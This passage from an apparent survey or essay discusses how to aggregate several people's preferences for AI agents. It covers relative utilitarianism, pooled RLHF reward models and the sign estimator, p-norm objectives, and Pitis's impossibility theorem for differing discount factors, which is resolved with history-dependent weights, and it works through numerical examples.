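Now suppose the scale covers all conceivable outcomes, so that dying is worth 0 and living with 1,001 toys is worth 1. If each child's result under the second option is worth 0.99, that option totals 4.95 and the first totals 4, so the fifth child is cured.

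Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining, because a fair compromise should ignore options that somebody would never accept. They recommend the other rule for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and need to make them consistently. The robot's position is similar to that of the policymakers, since its menu changes with the contents of the fridge.

They also apply the second rule to a firm that can charge students and adults different prices. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

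| | Students pay $20, adults $35 | Everyone pays $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' rescaled utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' rescaled utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Adding up dollars favours the single price. If there are as many students as adults, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices, because under a single price students lose a much larger share of their possible benefit than adults gain of theirs. Adding up dollars also weights people, giving more influence to those who can pay more.

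Under the second rule, the robot's choice can depend on which policies count as possible. Suppose someone realises that the robot could feed Bob peanuts, to which he is allergic. This policy would have a return of −8 for him and 0 for Alice. Bob's range is now 10 instead of 2, so cooking mostly Alice's dishes is worth 3/5 + 9/10 = 1.5, while cooking mostly Bob's is still worth 1.2. The robot switches to Alice's dishes because of a policy that nobody wants, so Bob's allergy reduces his influence over ordinary dinners. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing that this kind of scaling is sensitive to adding or deleting such options. The problem seems serious for an MDP, which usually contains many disastrous policies.

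In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that people could manipulate the result by changing how they evaluate an irrelevant option. They suggest openly choosing a benchmark instead, such as the outcome if no service is provided, and multiplying together everyone's gains over it. If the benchmark in the first table is a return of 0 for each person, the two policies score 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2. Making Bob's rewards 10 times larger changes the scores to 30 and 20 but leaves the ranking the same.

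The product needs no common unit, but like max-min it violates independence when applied to expected gains, because it ranks a coin flip between gains of (1, 0) and (0, 1) above either outcome.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Companies that train language models have to learn people's rewards before they can combine them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company then fits a reward model, which assigns a number $r(x)$ to each response $x$. The usual assumption is that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

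$$\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A difference of 0 in reward corresponds to a 50% chance of choosing $x$, a difference of 1 to 73%, and a difference of 2.2 to 90%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. The company then trains the language model to produce responses with high expected reward, while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model.

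Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the reward should be the average of all users' utilities. They concede in a footnote that their utilities concern sure outcomes, while Harsanyi's concern lotteries.

Suppose someone chooses a banana over a strawberry 73% of the time, and a strawberry over an apple 73% of the time. The reward model puts the strawberry halfway between the other two. But the same person may find a sure strawberry exactly as good as a 90% chance of a banana and a 10% chance of an apple. If the banana has vNM utility 1 and the apple 0, the strawberry has 0.9, not 0.5. Choices between sure fruits show how consistently people choose, but inferring what risks they would accept requires a further assumption.

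If people's choices were perfectly consistent, they would reveal only a ranking. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) considers this case by assuming an unlimited supply of error-free comparisons. The scale of an ordinary reward model comes entirely from people's inconsistency, so people who answer carelessly seem to have weaker preferences than people who answer carefully.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably find the most preferred language model from rankings of responses alone. One model may fix a factual error on one prompt while a second model improves the style on another, and rankings don't show which improvement matters more. Whitfill therefore collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses. Training with these judgments improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

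Willingness to pay measures strength of preference in dollars, so it has the same problem as before with the students and adults. It also doesn't reveal attitudes to risk. A company could learn vNM utilities by asking people to choose between one response for certain and a coin flip between two others. It would still need a common unit before adding different people's utilities.

### What pooling does to strong preferences

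In practice, companies usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, which gives people weights that nobody chose. Some of these weights depend on who takes part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than the preferences of society.

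Aouad and colleagues show that pooling can go wrong even with a representative group. In their example, 70% of users slightly prefer a new response to an old one, by 1 unit of utility. The other 30% dislike the new response by an amount $M$.

| $M$ | Average utility of the new response | Share of choices for the new response | Reward from the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
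| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

The old response always has a reward of 0. The new response has negative average utility in every row, but its pooled reward is positive. A mild supporter chooses the new response 73% of the time and the old one 27%, a net 0.46 votes for the new response. An opponent can contribute at most one vote against it. Among 100 users, the 70 supporters therefore contribute about 32 net votes for the new response, and the 30 opponents contribute at most 30 against it, however much they dislike it.

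Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general result, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the comparisons, where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing the first response. Someone who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, while someone who is 99% certain every time has a weight of about 0.01.

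As someone's utilities grow, their weight shrinks in about the same proportion, so their influence levels off instead of falling to zero. The opponents in the table also keep their 30 votes. The paper's conclusion that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit is therefore too strong.

Whether the pooled reward is wrong depends on the choice of units. Relative utilitarianism, applied to only these two responses, also favours the new one, by 70 to 30. We can say that the opponents should win only if we treat one person's utility of −10 and another's utility of 1 as amounts on the same scale. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide that scale, and neither do the choices, because the size of a person's utility here reflects only how reliably they choose.

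### Counting majorities instead

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model with a sign estimator. The standard method fits the model to the percentage of people who choose each response. The sign estimator only predicts the choice, and it counts an error whenever someone chooses the response with the lower reward, however small or large the difference.

If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response with the higher average utility always gets the majority of choices. Suppose half of the users prefer a new response by 3 and the other half prefer the old one by 1, so the average advantage of the new response is 1. The first half choose it 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so it gets about 61% of the choices. If the two halves instead preferred different responses by the same amount, the choices would be split evenly.

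The standard method can still fail under symmetry, because it fits one reward function to many comparisons at once. When no single reward function can produce all the percentages, the closest fit may get some majorities wrong.

The example with 70% mild supporters and 30% strong opponents is not symmetric, and the sign estimator doesn't solve it. The new response gets just over half of the choices, so the sign estimator favours it too. Aouad and colleagues accept that no method can recover average utility for every population.

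Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other, for 43,834 pairs of responses. The researchers computed a utility function for each person from these probabilities and treated the average of the functions as the correct answer. They then generated random choices and fitted reward models to them.

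| | Standard method | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the correct average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the correct average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with differences between people 12 times larger | 18.2% | 11.2% |

These are clear improvements, and the simulated population was not symmetric. The sign estimator also did better than a more complicated method that sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each. But 41° is a large error, and the test cannot show whether different people's utilities share a meaningful unit, because the "correct" utilities came from choice probabilities.

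Even with perfect symmetry, the sign estimator recovers only the ranking of responses. If utility is a weighted sum of features, it also recovers the average utility, up to a positive scale factor. Aouad and colleagues note that two reward functions that rank responses the same way can lead to different language models after training.

A company could instead learn each person's preferences separately, but it would then have to choose the weights itself. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, and takes the weights as given. The paper studies alternatives that avoid weighing utilities against each other, such as drawing a person at random and using that person's favourite model. Making Bob's utilities 10 times larger has no effect on this rule, and nobody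 can gain by lying about their preferences. But if Alice and Bob each hate the other's favourite and like a compromise almost as much as their own, the random draw still never selects the compromise.

### Power means instead of sums

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, consider rules that give more importance to low rewards. The rewards may belong to different groups of people or to different aims, such as helpfulness and safety. With positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, they combine rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$ into

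$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

They call this a $p$-norm. If $p=1$, it is the weighted sum. Lower values of $p$ make low rewards matter more, and at $p=-\infty$ only the lowest reward counts. With two equal weights, the formula gives these results:

| $p$ | Rewards of 9 and 1 | Rewards of 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ | 1 | 4 |

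If $p$ is below 1, the rule violates one of Harsanyi's axioms, and as with max-min, which one depends on whether one takes the expectation before or after applying the formula. Xiong and Singh's algorithm applies the formula to expected rewards, which satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence. They first introduce the formula for single responses, though, and applying it to each response before taking the expectation satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference.

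The algorithm still uses weighted sums as intermediate steps. It sets a target for the combined reward and finds the nearest point that meets it. It then trains the language model on a weighted sum that moves the expected rewards towards that point, and repeats. The weights change during training, so an objective that is falling short can get more weight. If the company already has the best model for each separate objective, it can combine their output probabilities to get the best model for any weighted sum, with almost no further training.

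The weights $\alpha_i$ in the formula still have to be determined. Xiong and Singh propose estimating them from how often people report each objective in their comparisons. These frequencies may show which objectives people care about, but they don't determine the unit of each reward.

Unless $p=1$, the choice also depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Adding 10 to the second reward in the last table changes (9, 1) to (9, 11) and (4, 4) to (4, 14). The lowest rewards are now 9 and 4, so the rule that looks only at the lowest reward reverses its choice. People's comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Xiong and Singh assume that every reward function has the same known average under some baseline policy. To use a weighted sum, the designer has to decide how much a gain for Alice counts against a gain for Bob, and the other rules in this family also require deciding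 when the two are equally well off.

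## Why different discount factors rule out a fixed weighted sum

Suppose a robot's designer has decided how to weigh Alice's gains against Bob's. If Alice and Bob discount the future at the same rate, the robot can maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. But people differ in patience, and when the discount factors differ, a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values is no longer the value of any Markovian reward function, except in special cases. Pitis notes that computer scientists who merged several reward functions into one had assumed equal discount factors without justifying it.

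### Work and play

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that each day either works or plays. His example is about one person's competing motives, but here we give each motive to a different person. Alice cares only about work, gets a reward of 0.3 for each day of it, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Bob cares only about play, gets a reward of 0.5 for each day of it, and has a discount factor of 0.5. The agent values a plan by adding Alice's value for it to Bob's.

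| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

Seen from today, a day of play is worth 0.5 if it happens today, 0.25 tomorrow and 0.125 the day after. A day of work is worth 0.3, 0.27 and 0.243 on the same days. Play is worth more than work only if it happens today, so the best plan is to play today and work every day after that.

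The next morning, the agent faces the same choice. If it adds up the values again, play is still worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays and puts off work until the next day. An agent that replans every day therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans. (Working today and playing ever after, which is not one of the four, would be worse still, at 0.80.) Alice wants work every day and Bob wants play every day, so neither would ever change plans like this. The inconsistency appears only when the agent adds their values.

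The agent could follow the best plan if it remembered that it had already played, but a Markovian reward can't make it follow that plan. Because there is only one state, such a reward consists of one number for work and one for play, so either always working or always playing is among the best policies. Choosing randomly doesn't help either, because playing with probability $q$ every day is worth $3-2q$, which is at most 3.

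The same thing can happen when two people receive identical rewards. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, imagine that Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once. In that year each of them loses $1 million, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, which gives these values in millions of dollars:

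| When they renovate | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate immediately, and Bob never wants to. The sum is highest, at 14.11, if they wait exactly two years. A random policy that renovates with probability 1/4 each year helps a little, but its value is still lower, at 13.67.

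An agent that recomputes the sum every year will always want to wait two more years, so it will never renovate. That is Bob's favourite outcome, just as playing forever was. If the agent instead keeps to its original plan, Bob gets a short concession and Alice gets what she wants forever after. Keeping to the plan therefore lets Alice's preferences govern the distant future, and it isn't obvious that Bob should want that.

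### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps some other way of combining the two preferences would avoid the problem. Pitis proves that none does, given five conditions. Each person's preferences and the aggregate preference must satisfy the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency, and Pareto indifference must link the aggregate to the individuals. Pitis adds two more:

- Unrestricted domain: there is an aggregate preference for every combination of individual preferences that satisfy the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency.
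- Sensitivity: for each person, some change in that person's preferences changes the aggregate preference while everyone else's preferences stay the same.

If there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no aggregate preference meets all five conditions.

The proof combines Harsanyi's theorem with the derivation of rewards from dynamic consistency. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the aggregate value is $w_AV_A+w_BV_B$ plus a constant, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are Alice's and Bob's weights. The derivation implies that Alice's values, Bob's values and the aggregate values all have the generalised Bellman form. For a given state $s$ and action $a$, let $\gamma_A$, $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_\Sigma$ be the three discount factors for this step.

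Take two plans, $\Pi$ and $\Lambda$, for everything after $a$. Let $D_A$ be how much more $\Pi$ will be worth than $\Lambda$ to Alice tomorrow, and let $D_B$ be the same difference for Bob. We can calculate in two ways how much more "$a$, then $\Pi$" is worth than "$a$, then $\Lambda$" to the aggregate today.

We can apply Harsanyi's theorem today and then use each person's Bellman form. The reward for $a$ is the same under both plans and cancels out, so Alice's difference today is $\gamma_AD_A$ and Bob's is $\gamma_BD_B$. The aggregate difference is

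$$w_A\gamma_AD_A+w_B\gamma_BD_B.$$

Or we can use the aggregate's own Bellman form and then apply Harsanyi's theorem to tomorrow's values. This gives

$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_AD_A+w_BD_B).$$

The two answers must agree for every pair of plans. For a pair between which Bob is indifferent and Alice is not, $D_B=0$, so $w_A\gamma_A=w_A\gamma_\Sigma$. If Alice's weight isn't zero, then $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_A$. Likewise, a pair between which only Alice is indifferent gives $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_B$ if Bob's weight isn't zero. Both equations can hold only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

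Such pairs are easy to find in the work-and-play example:

| Plan from tomorrow | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| Work once, then play forever | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90% chance of working forever, 10% of playing forever | 2.70 | 0.10 |

Bob is indifferent between "play once, then work" and "work once, then play", so only Alice's values contribute to the difference between them in the weighted sum. Her values differ by 2.4, or by 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 when seen from a day earlier, so the aggregate discount factor has to be 0.9. Alice is indifferent between "play once, then work" and the lottery, so only Bob's values contribute to that difference. His values differ by 0.4, or by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 when seen from a day earlier, so the aggregate discount factor also has to be 0.5.

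Pitis uses unrestricted domain to guarantee that there are pairs of continuations between which only one person is indifferent. He supposes that Alice ranks three policies in one order and Bob ranks them in the reverse order. Each of them then considers some mixture of the top and bottom policies exactly as good as the middle one. If their mixtures differ, then for each mixture, only one of them is indifferent between it and the middle policy. The argument also works without unrestricted domain for any two people with nonzero weights and different discount factors, as long as each has a preference between two continuations that leave the other indifferent. This last condition is independent prospects, which also made Harsanyi's weights unique.

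Pitis takes the sensitivity condition to imply that nobody's weight is zero, but the condition as worded doesn't imply this. An agent could adopt the preferences of whoever has the higher discount factor for some chosen state and action, with ties going to Alice. Bob's preferences can change what this agent does, because they could make him the more patient one, so the sensitivity condition holds as worded. The other four conditions also hold, since the agent always has the preferences of one consistent person. Yet the agent gives the other person no weight, so the theorem needs to require explicitly that everyone's weight is nonzero.

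### A compromise discount factor

A designer might hope to settle on a discount factor between Alice's and Bob's, say 0.7. In the work-and-play example this violates Pareto indifference. Suppose the agent plays with some probability each day, and we raise the chance of play today by 9 percentage points, lower it tomorrow by 28 and raise it the day after by 20. The discounted change in the number of days of play is

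$$0.09-0.28\gamma+0.20\gamma^2=0.2\,(\gamma-0.5)(\gamma-0.9).$$

This is zero for Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5, and for Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, so both are indifferent to the change. With a discount factor of 0.7 it is −0.008, so an agent that uses this factor is indifferent only if it gives work and play the same reward, in which case it has no preferences at all.

Only discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 pass the test, and neither gives a compromise between Alice and Bob. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has one reward for work and another for play ranks all plans either as Alice does or in exactly the opposite order, so Bob's preferences have no influence. A discount factor of 0.5 likewise removes Alice's influence.

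### The same ranking whatever came before

The proof assumes that the same weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ apply to today's values and to tomorrow's, after the agent has taken action $a$. Harsanyi's theorem justifies this only if a single aggregate preference covers the prospects from every state and ranks them the same way whatever happened earlier.

None of the five conditions states this premise. Pitis explains that it comes from how the things being ranked are defined. A prospect consists of a state and a policy, with no record of the past, and comparing prospects from different states relies on the imagined choice from behind a veil of ignorance. The premise is harmless for Alice and Bob individually, because their own rewards don't depend on the past.

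With fixed weights, the aggregate ranking in this example cannot both ignore the past and be dynamically consistent. After one day of play, the agent can either work from now on or play once more and then work. It compared the same two prospects the day before, so a ranking that ignores the past must again favor playing once more, by 3.20 to 3.00. But dynamic consistency requires the agent to start working, because on the first day it preferred one day of play to two, by 3.20 to 3.18. If the weights could change after the agent acted, the prospects could have different values on the second day, and the contradiction would disappear.

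Economists have a useful vocabulary for this. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, sets out three properties that Yoram Halevy distinguished. They concern choices between payments at different dates:

- Stationarity: today's ranking of two payments stays the same if both move later by the same amount.
- Time invariance: tomorrow's ranking of payments one and two days away is the same as today's ranking of payments one and two days away, and so on for other delays.
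- Time consistency: tomorrow's ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same as today's.

Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. An agent that adds up Alice's and Bob's values afresh each day is time-invariant, so if it isn't stationary, it can't be time-consistent either. Writers who treat stationarity and time consistency as the same thing in effect assume time invariance, which seems reasonable for one person with stable tastes but much less so for a group. The economists Millner and Heal rely on this distinction when they argue that weights may depend on time.

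### Earlier results on consumption streams

Economists had reached similar conclusions about consumption streams, which specify how much people consume in each period. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, considers social preferences that respect the Pareto principle, are time-consistent and do not depend on the past. These conditions require each person's utility to be a sum over time, and social welfare to be a weighted sum of those utilities. If social preferences must also be stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber derives the results with and without uncertainty, and concludes that real people are unlikely to meet the conditions.

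In Zuber's setting, each person can have a separate consumption stream. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, assume that everyone shares one stream, which is closer to the situation of a couple with one kitchen. A shared stream makes an impossibility result harder to prove, because Alice's consumption can't change without changing Bob's. Jackson and Yariv still find that if people's discount factors differ, every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent.

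Jackson and Yariv's working paper *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) illustrates this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Their total discounted utility is 10 + 10 = 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

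The reversal is an example of present bias, which means being more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. The couple's total counts utility tomorrow (day one) at 65% of utility today, utility on day two at about 68% of utility on day one, and utility on day three at about 72% of utility on day two. This percentage climbs towards 80% because the weight on Constantine's utility shrinks faster than the weight on Patience's. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum has this bias if the people in it share one utility function for consumption and at least two with different discount factors have positive weight. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum multiplies utility $t$ periods away by $1/(1+t)$. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have often used to describe individuals.

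Their general theorem covers any collective utility function that varies smoothly with consumption and respects unanimity, not just weighted sums. Respecting unanimity means that if everyone finds one stream at least as good as another, the collective does too, and likewise for strict preference. Their definition of time consistency includes stationarity. The ranking of two streams must stay the same when the same period of consumption is placed before both, and when both are changed in the same way in a period where they are equal. By a theorem of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, a continuous collective utility function with these properties must be a discounted sum with a single discount factor.

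The rest of the proof shows that this factor has to be somebody's. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0, another has 1, and the collective uses the average, 0.5. Take a stream with equal consumption in three periods, and change it by small amounts in the proportions shown. If utility is equal to consumption, the gains are:

| Change in the three periods | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
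|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Both people like the change in the first row, but the collective rejects it, which violates unanimity. The impatient person gains because some consumption comes sooner, and the patient person gains because the increase in the third period outweighs the loss in the second. The collective, whose discount factor lies between theirs, gives too much weight to the second-period loss to accept the change. The changes of 9, 28 and 20 percentage points in the work-and-play example work the same way. With at least five periods, a further argument shows that if the collective shares its discount factor with only one person, it must also share that person's utility function for consumption. That person is then a dictator, although a different set of people may have a different dictator.

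Majority voting doesn't help either. Suppose each of the table's three columns is a voter. The voters with factors 0 and 1 prefer the first change to no change, and those with factors 0 and 0.5 prefer the second change to the first. But those with factors 0.5 and 1 prefer no change to the second change, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Jackson and Yariv show that majority rule produces such cycles for some streams whenever everyone has the same utility function for consumption and no majority shares a discount factor.

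The impossibility requires streams with several periods. If everyone has the same utility function, using the average discount factor respects unanimity when there are only two periods or when each option is a single payment on a known date.

The problem returns when the date of a single payment is uncertain. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) consider people who share a utility function for money and differ only in how they discount it. Under Harsanyi's theorem, society's discounting of a fixed payment is a weighted sum of the individual discount functions. This sum is stationary only if all the weight is on one discount rate.

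Mu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting society violate independence. When the date of a payment is uncertain, their rule takes the sure delay that each person finds equally good and averages these delays. Suppose a payment will arrive either now or in two years, with equal probability. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 finds this as good as a sure delay of 0.68 years, and a person with 0.9 finds it as good as 0.95 years. With equal weights, society treats the gamble as a sure delay of 0.81 years. Postponing everything by a year adds exactly one year to all three delays, so it can't reverse a ranking. They prove that every stationary social preference that respects unanimity has this form, given mild conditions such as preferring more money and earlier payment. The rule is attractive for choosing between projects with uncertain completion dates, but it covers only one payment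 per project, so it can't be used for a robot that serves dinner every night and therefore produces a stream of rewards.

### People who choose for others

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked whether people who choose on behalf of a group show the same inconsistency. According to the working paper, sixty people took part in six sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each made 38 choices between two options that set payoffs for three group members. After every choice, the computer paired participants at random, and each received what a randomly assigned group member would get under their partner's choice, so no one's choice affected their own pay. Pay averaged $39 plus a $5 fee.

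Nobody had to wait for money either. To control how patient each group member was, the researchers used coloured tokens to represent dates. A blue token stood for consumption now and was worth one cent. For a member with a discount factor of 0.9, a red token, which stood for consumption one period later, was worth 0.9 cents, and a grey token, for two periods later, was worth 0.81 cents. In the main sessions, participants saw only the resulting payoffs. Participants in extra sessions saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

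One pair of choices involved members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third member who always got 80:

| Option | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

Someone who maximises the total takes the 105 when it is available now, but prefers the 160 when both options are delayed by one period. More than a third of the participants made this pair of choices. Over all such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased, and only one of the sixty was time-consistent. The others were biased towards the future or inconsistent in mixed ways. If everyone had chosen at random, the probability of finding at least 75% present-biased would have been about $10^{-28}$.

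Jackson and Yariv also estimated what the participants cared about by fitting a rule that adds up the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Just under a third behaved like pure utilitarians, and most of the others gave inequality some weight. Even with a separate penalty for each participant, the rule matched only 82% of choices.

These results are good evidence that people add up payoffs when they choose for others, with some concern for equality. They are weaker evidence about attitudes to time, since most participants saw only lists of payoffs, and anyone who maximises the totals in the table will reverse their choice whatever they think about waiting. This is close to the theorem's point that adding up the values of consistent people is enough to produce an inconsistent planner.

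### What the Markov decision process adds

In the economists' models, an option is usually a list of amounts for each date. In an MDP, the agent's actions also change the state, and discount factors may depend on the state and action. Pitis's proof applies to each state and action separately, so a weighted sum with fixed weights is possible only if Alice and Bob agree on every discount factor. If they agree about cleaning and disagree only about the discount factor for cooking, the contradiction still arises for cooking.

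The two results also rely on different assumptions. Pitis assumes only Pareto indifference, so the theorem applies even to an agent that gives someone a negative weight. Jackson and Yariv need the stronger unanimity condition, but they don't use lotteries or the vNM axioms. Giving up expected utility for the aggregate would therefore avoid Pitis's theorem but not theirs.

In practice, this means the agent needs memory. Bahmani and colleagues take the sum of everyone's values from the starting state as given, rather than deriving an aggregate preference from axioms, and look for the policy that maximises that sum. This policy needs to remember only how many steps have passed, and it never has to choose at random.

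The algorithm first finds the best policy for the most patient person, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient, and so on. It then determines when departing from this policy is worthwhile. In the work-and-play example, Alice is the most patient, so the long-term policy is to work. Playing on the first day gives Bob a gain of 0.5 and Alice a loss of 0.3. A day later the gain is 0.25 and the loss 0.27, and from then on the loss is always larger. The agent therefore has to consider departures only on the first day. In general, the algorithm lists the possible departures up to the point where none can be worthwhile, and works backwards from there.

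The algorithm must look further ahead when the discount factors are closer together. In one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it must look 762 steps ahead. Unless the factors are extremely close, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Forbidding memory doesn't make the task easier. They prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with only two people who receive identical rewards, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

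## Letting the weights depend on history

When Alice and Bob have different discount factors, the contradiction arises because the agent keeps each person's weight the same from today to tomorrow. Pitis proves that if the weights can change after each step, some aggregate preference meets all the conditions of the impossibility theorem. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so a less patient person's weight falls faster.

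### How the weights have to change

The derivation repeats the calculation that produced the contradiction, but gives Alice and Bob new weights, $w'_A$ and $w'_B$, tomorrow. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ again be the differences between two plans in tomorrow's values. With today's weights, the aggregate difference today is still $w_A\gamma_AD_A+w_B\gamma_BD_B$, but the aggregate's own Bellman form now makes it $\gamma_\Sigma(w'_AD_A+w'_BD_B)$. The two expressions agree for every pair of plans if

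$$w'_A=\frac{w_A\gamma_A}{\gamma_\Sigma},\qquad w'_B=\frac{w_B\gamma_B}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

The aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ cancels out of the ratio $w'_B/w'_A$, so today's weights and the two people's discount factors determine how much Bob counts relative to Alice tomorrow. Repeating the step gives weights for every possible history.

In the work-and-play example, Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 1. If we set $\gamma_\Sigma=1$ for simplicity, their weights after one day of play are 0.9 and 0.5:

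| Plan from the second day | Alice, weighted | Bob, weighted | Sum | Sum with the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| Play once more, then work | 2.43 | 0.25 | 2.68 | 3.20 |

The agent now starts work as planned. Each plan's new sum is its first-day value (3.20 or 3.18) minus the 0.5 from the first day of play, so the two plans must rank the same on the second day as on the first.

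The weights in this example depend only on the date, although Pitis says that the agent must keep track of past play so that repeated play earns less. They would also be 0.9 and 0.5 after a day of work, so an agent that worked on the first day by mistake would not compensate Bob on the second. The agent's past actions affect the weights only if the discount factors depend on the action. If Bob's discount factor were 0.5 for playing and 0.9 for working, his weight would be 0.25 after two days of play and 0.81 after two days of work. The weights change here although nobody has learned anything, but when people disagree about probabilities, evidence can also change the weights.

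### One extra number per person

A reward that depended on the whole history would be impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis needs to add only one number $y_i$ per person to the state. It starts at 1, and after each step the agent replaces it with

$$y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i(s,a)}{\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)}.$$

A person's current weight is the original weight multiplied by $y_i$, so the aggregate reward for an action is $\sum_i w_iy_iR_i(s,a)$. This reward is Markovian again because it depends only on the action and the enlarged state.

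With $\gamma_\Sigma=0.9$, Alice's weight stays at 1 and Bob's is multiplied by 5/9 each day. The reward for a day of work is always 0.3, while the reward for a day of play is 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. A standard algorithm that maximises these rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 will play once and then work.

This memory is easier to maintain than the accumulated rewards that a max-min objective needs, because the agent doesn't have to keep observing rewards. To update $y_i$, it only needs to know the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the discount factors.

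### A discount factor that the axioms leave open

The theorem doesn't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$. Pitis mentions several ways to choose it, including these two:

| Choice | $\gamma_\Sigma$ for the first step | Alice's and Bob's weights after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest individual discount factor | 0.9 | 1 and 0.56 |
| Keep the sum of the weights at 1 | 0.7 | 0.64 and 0.36 |

The ratio of the weights is 9 to 5 in both rows, so the agent behaves the same way in both. The choice between rows affects only comparisons between different histories, such as whether the agent's position on the second day is better than its position on the first. Alice's and Bob's preferences don't settle these comparisons, because the ratio of their weights doesn't determine the overall scale.

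Another option is to extend the imagined choice behind a veil of ignorance to prospects with different pasts. Pitis calls the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work. The warning matters because the choice affects behaviour once the designer modifies the rule, though not before.

### The first day decides

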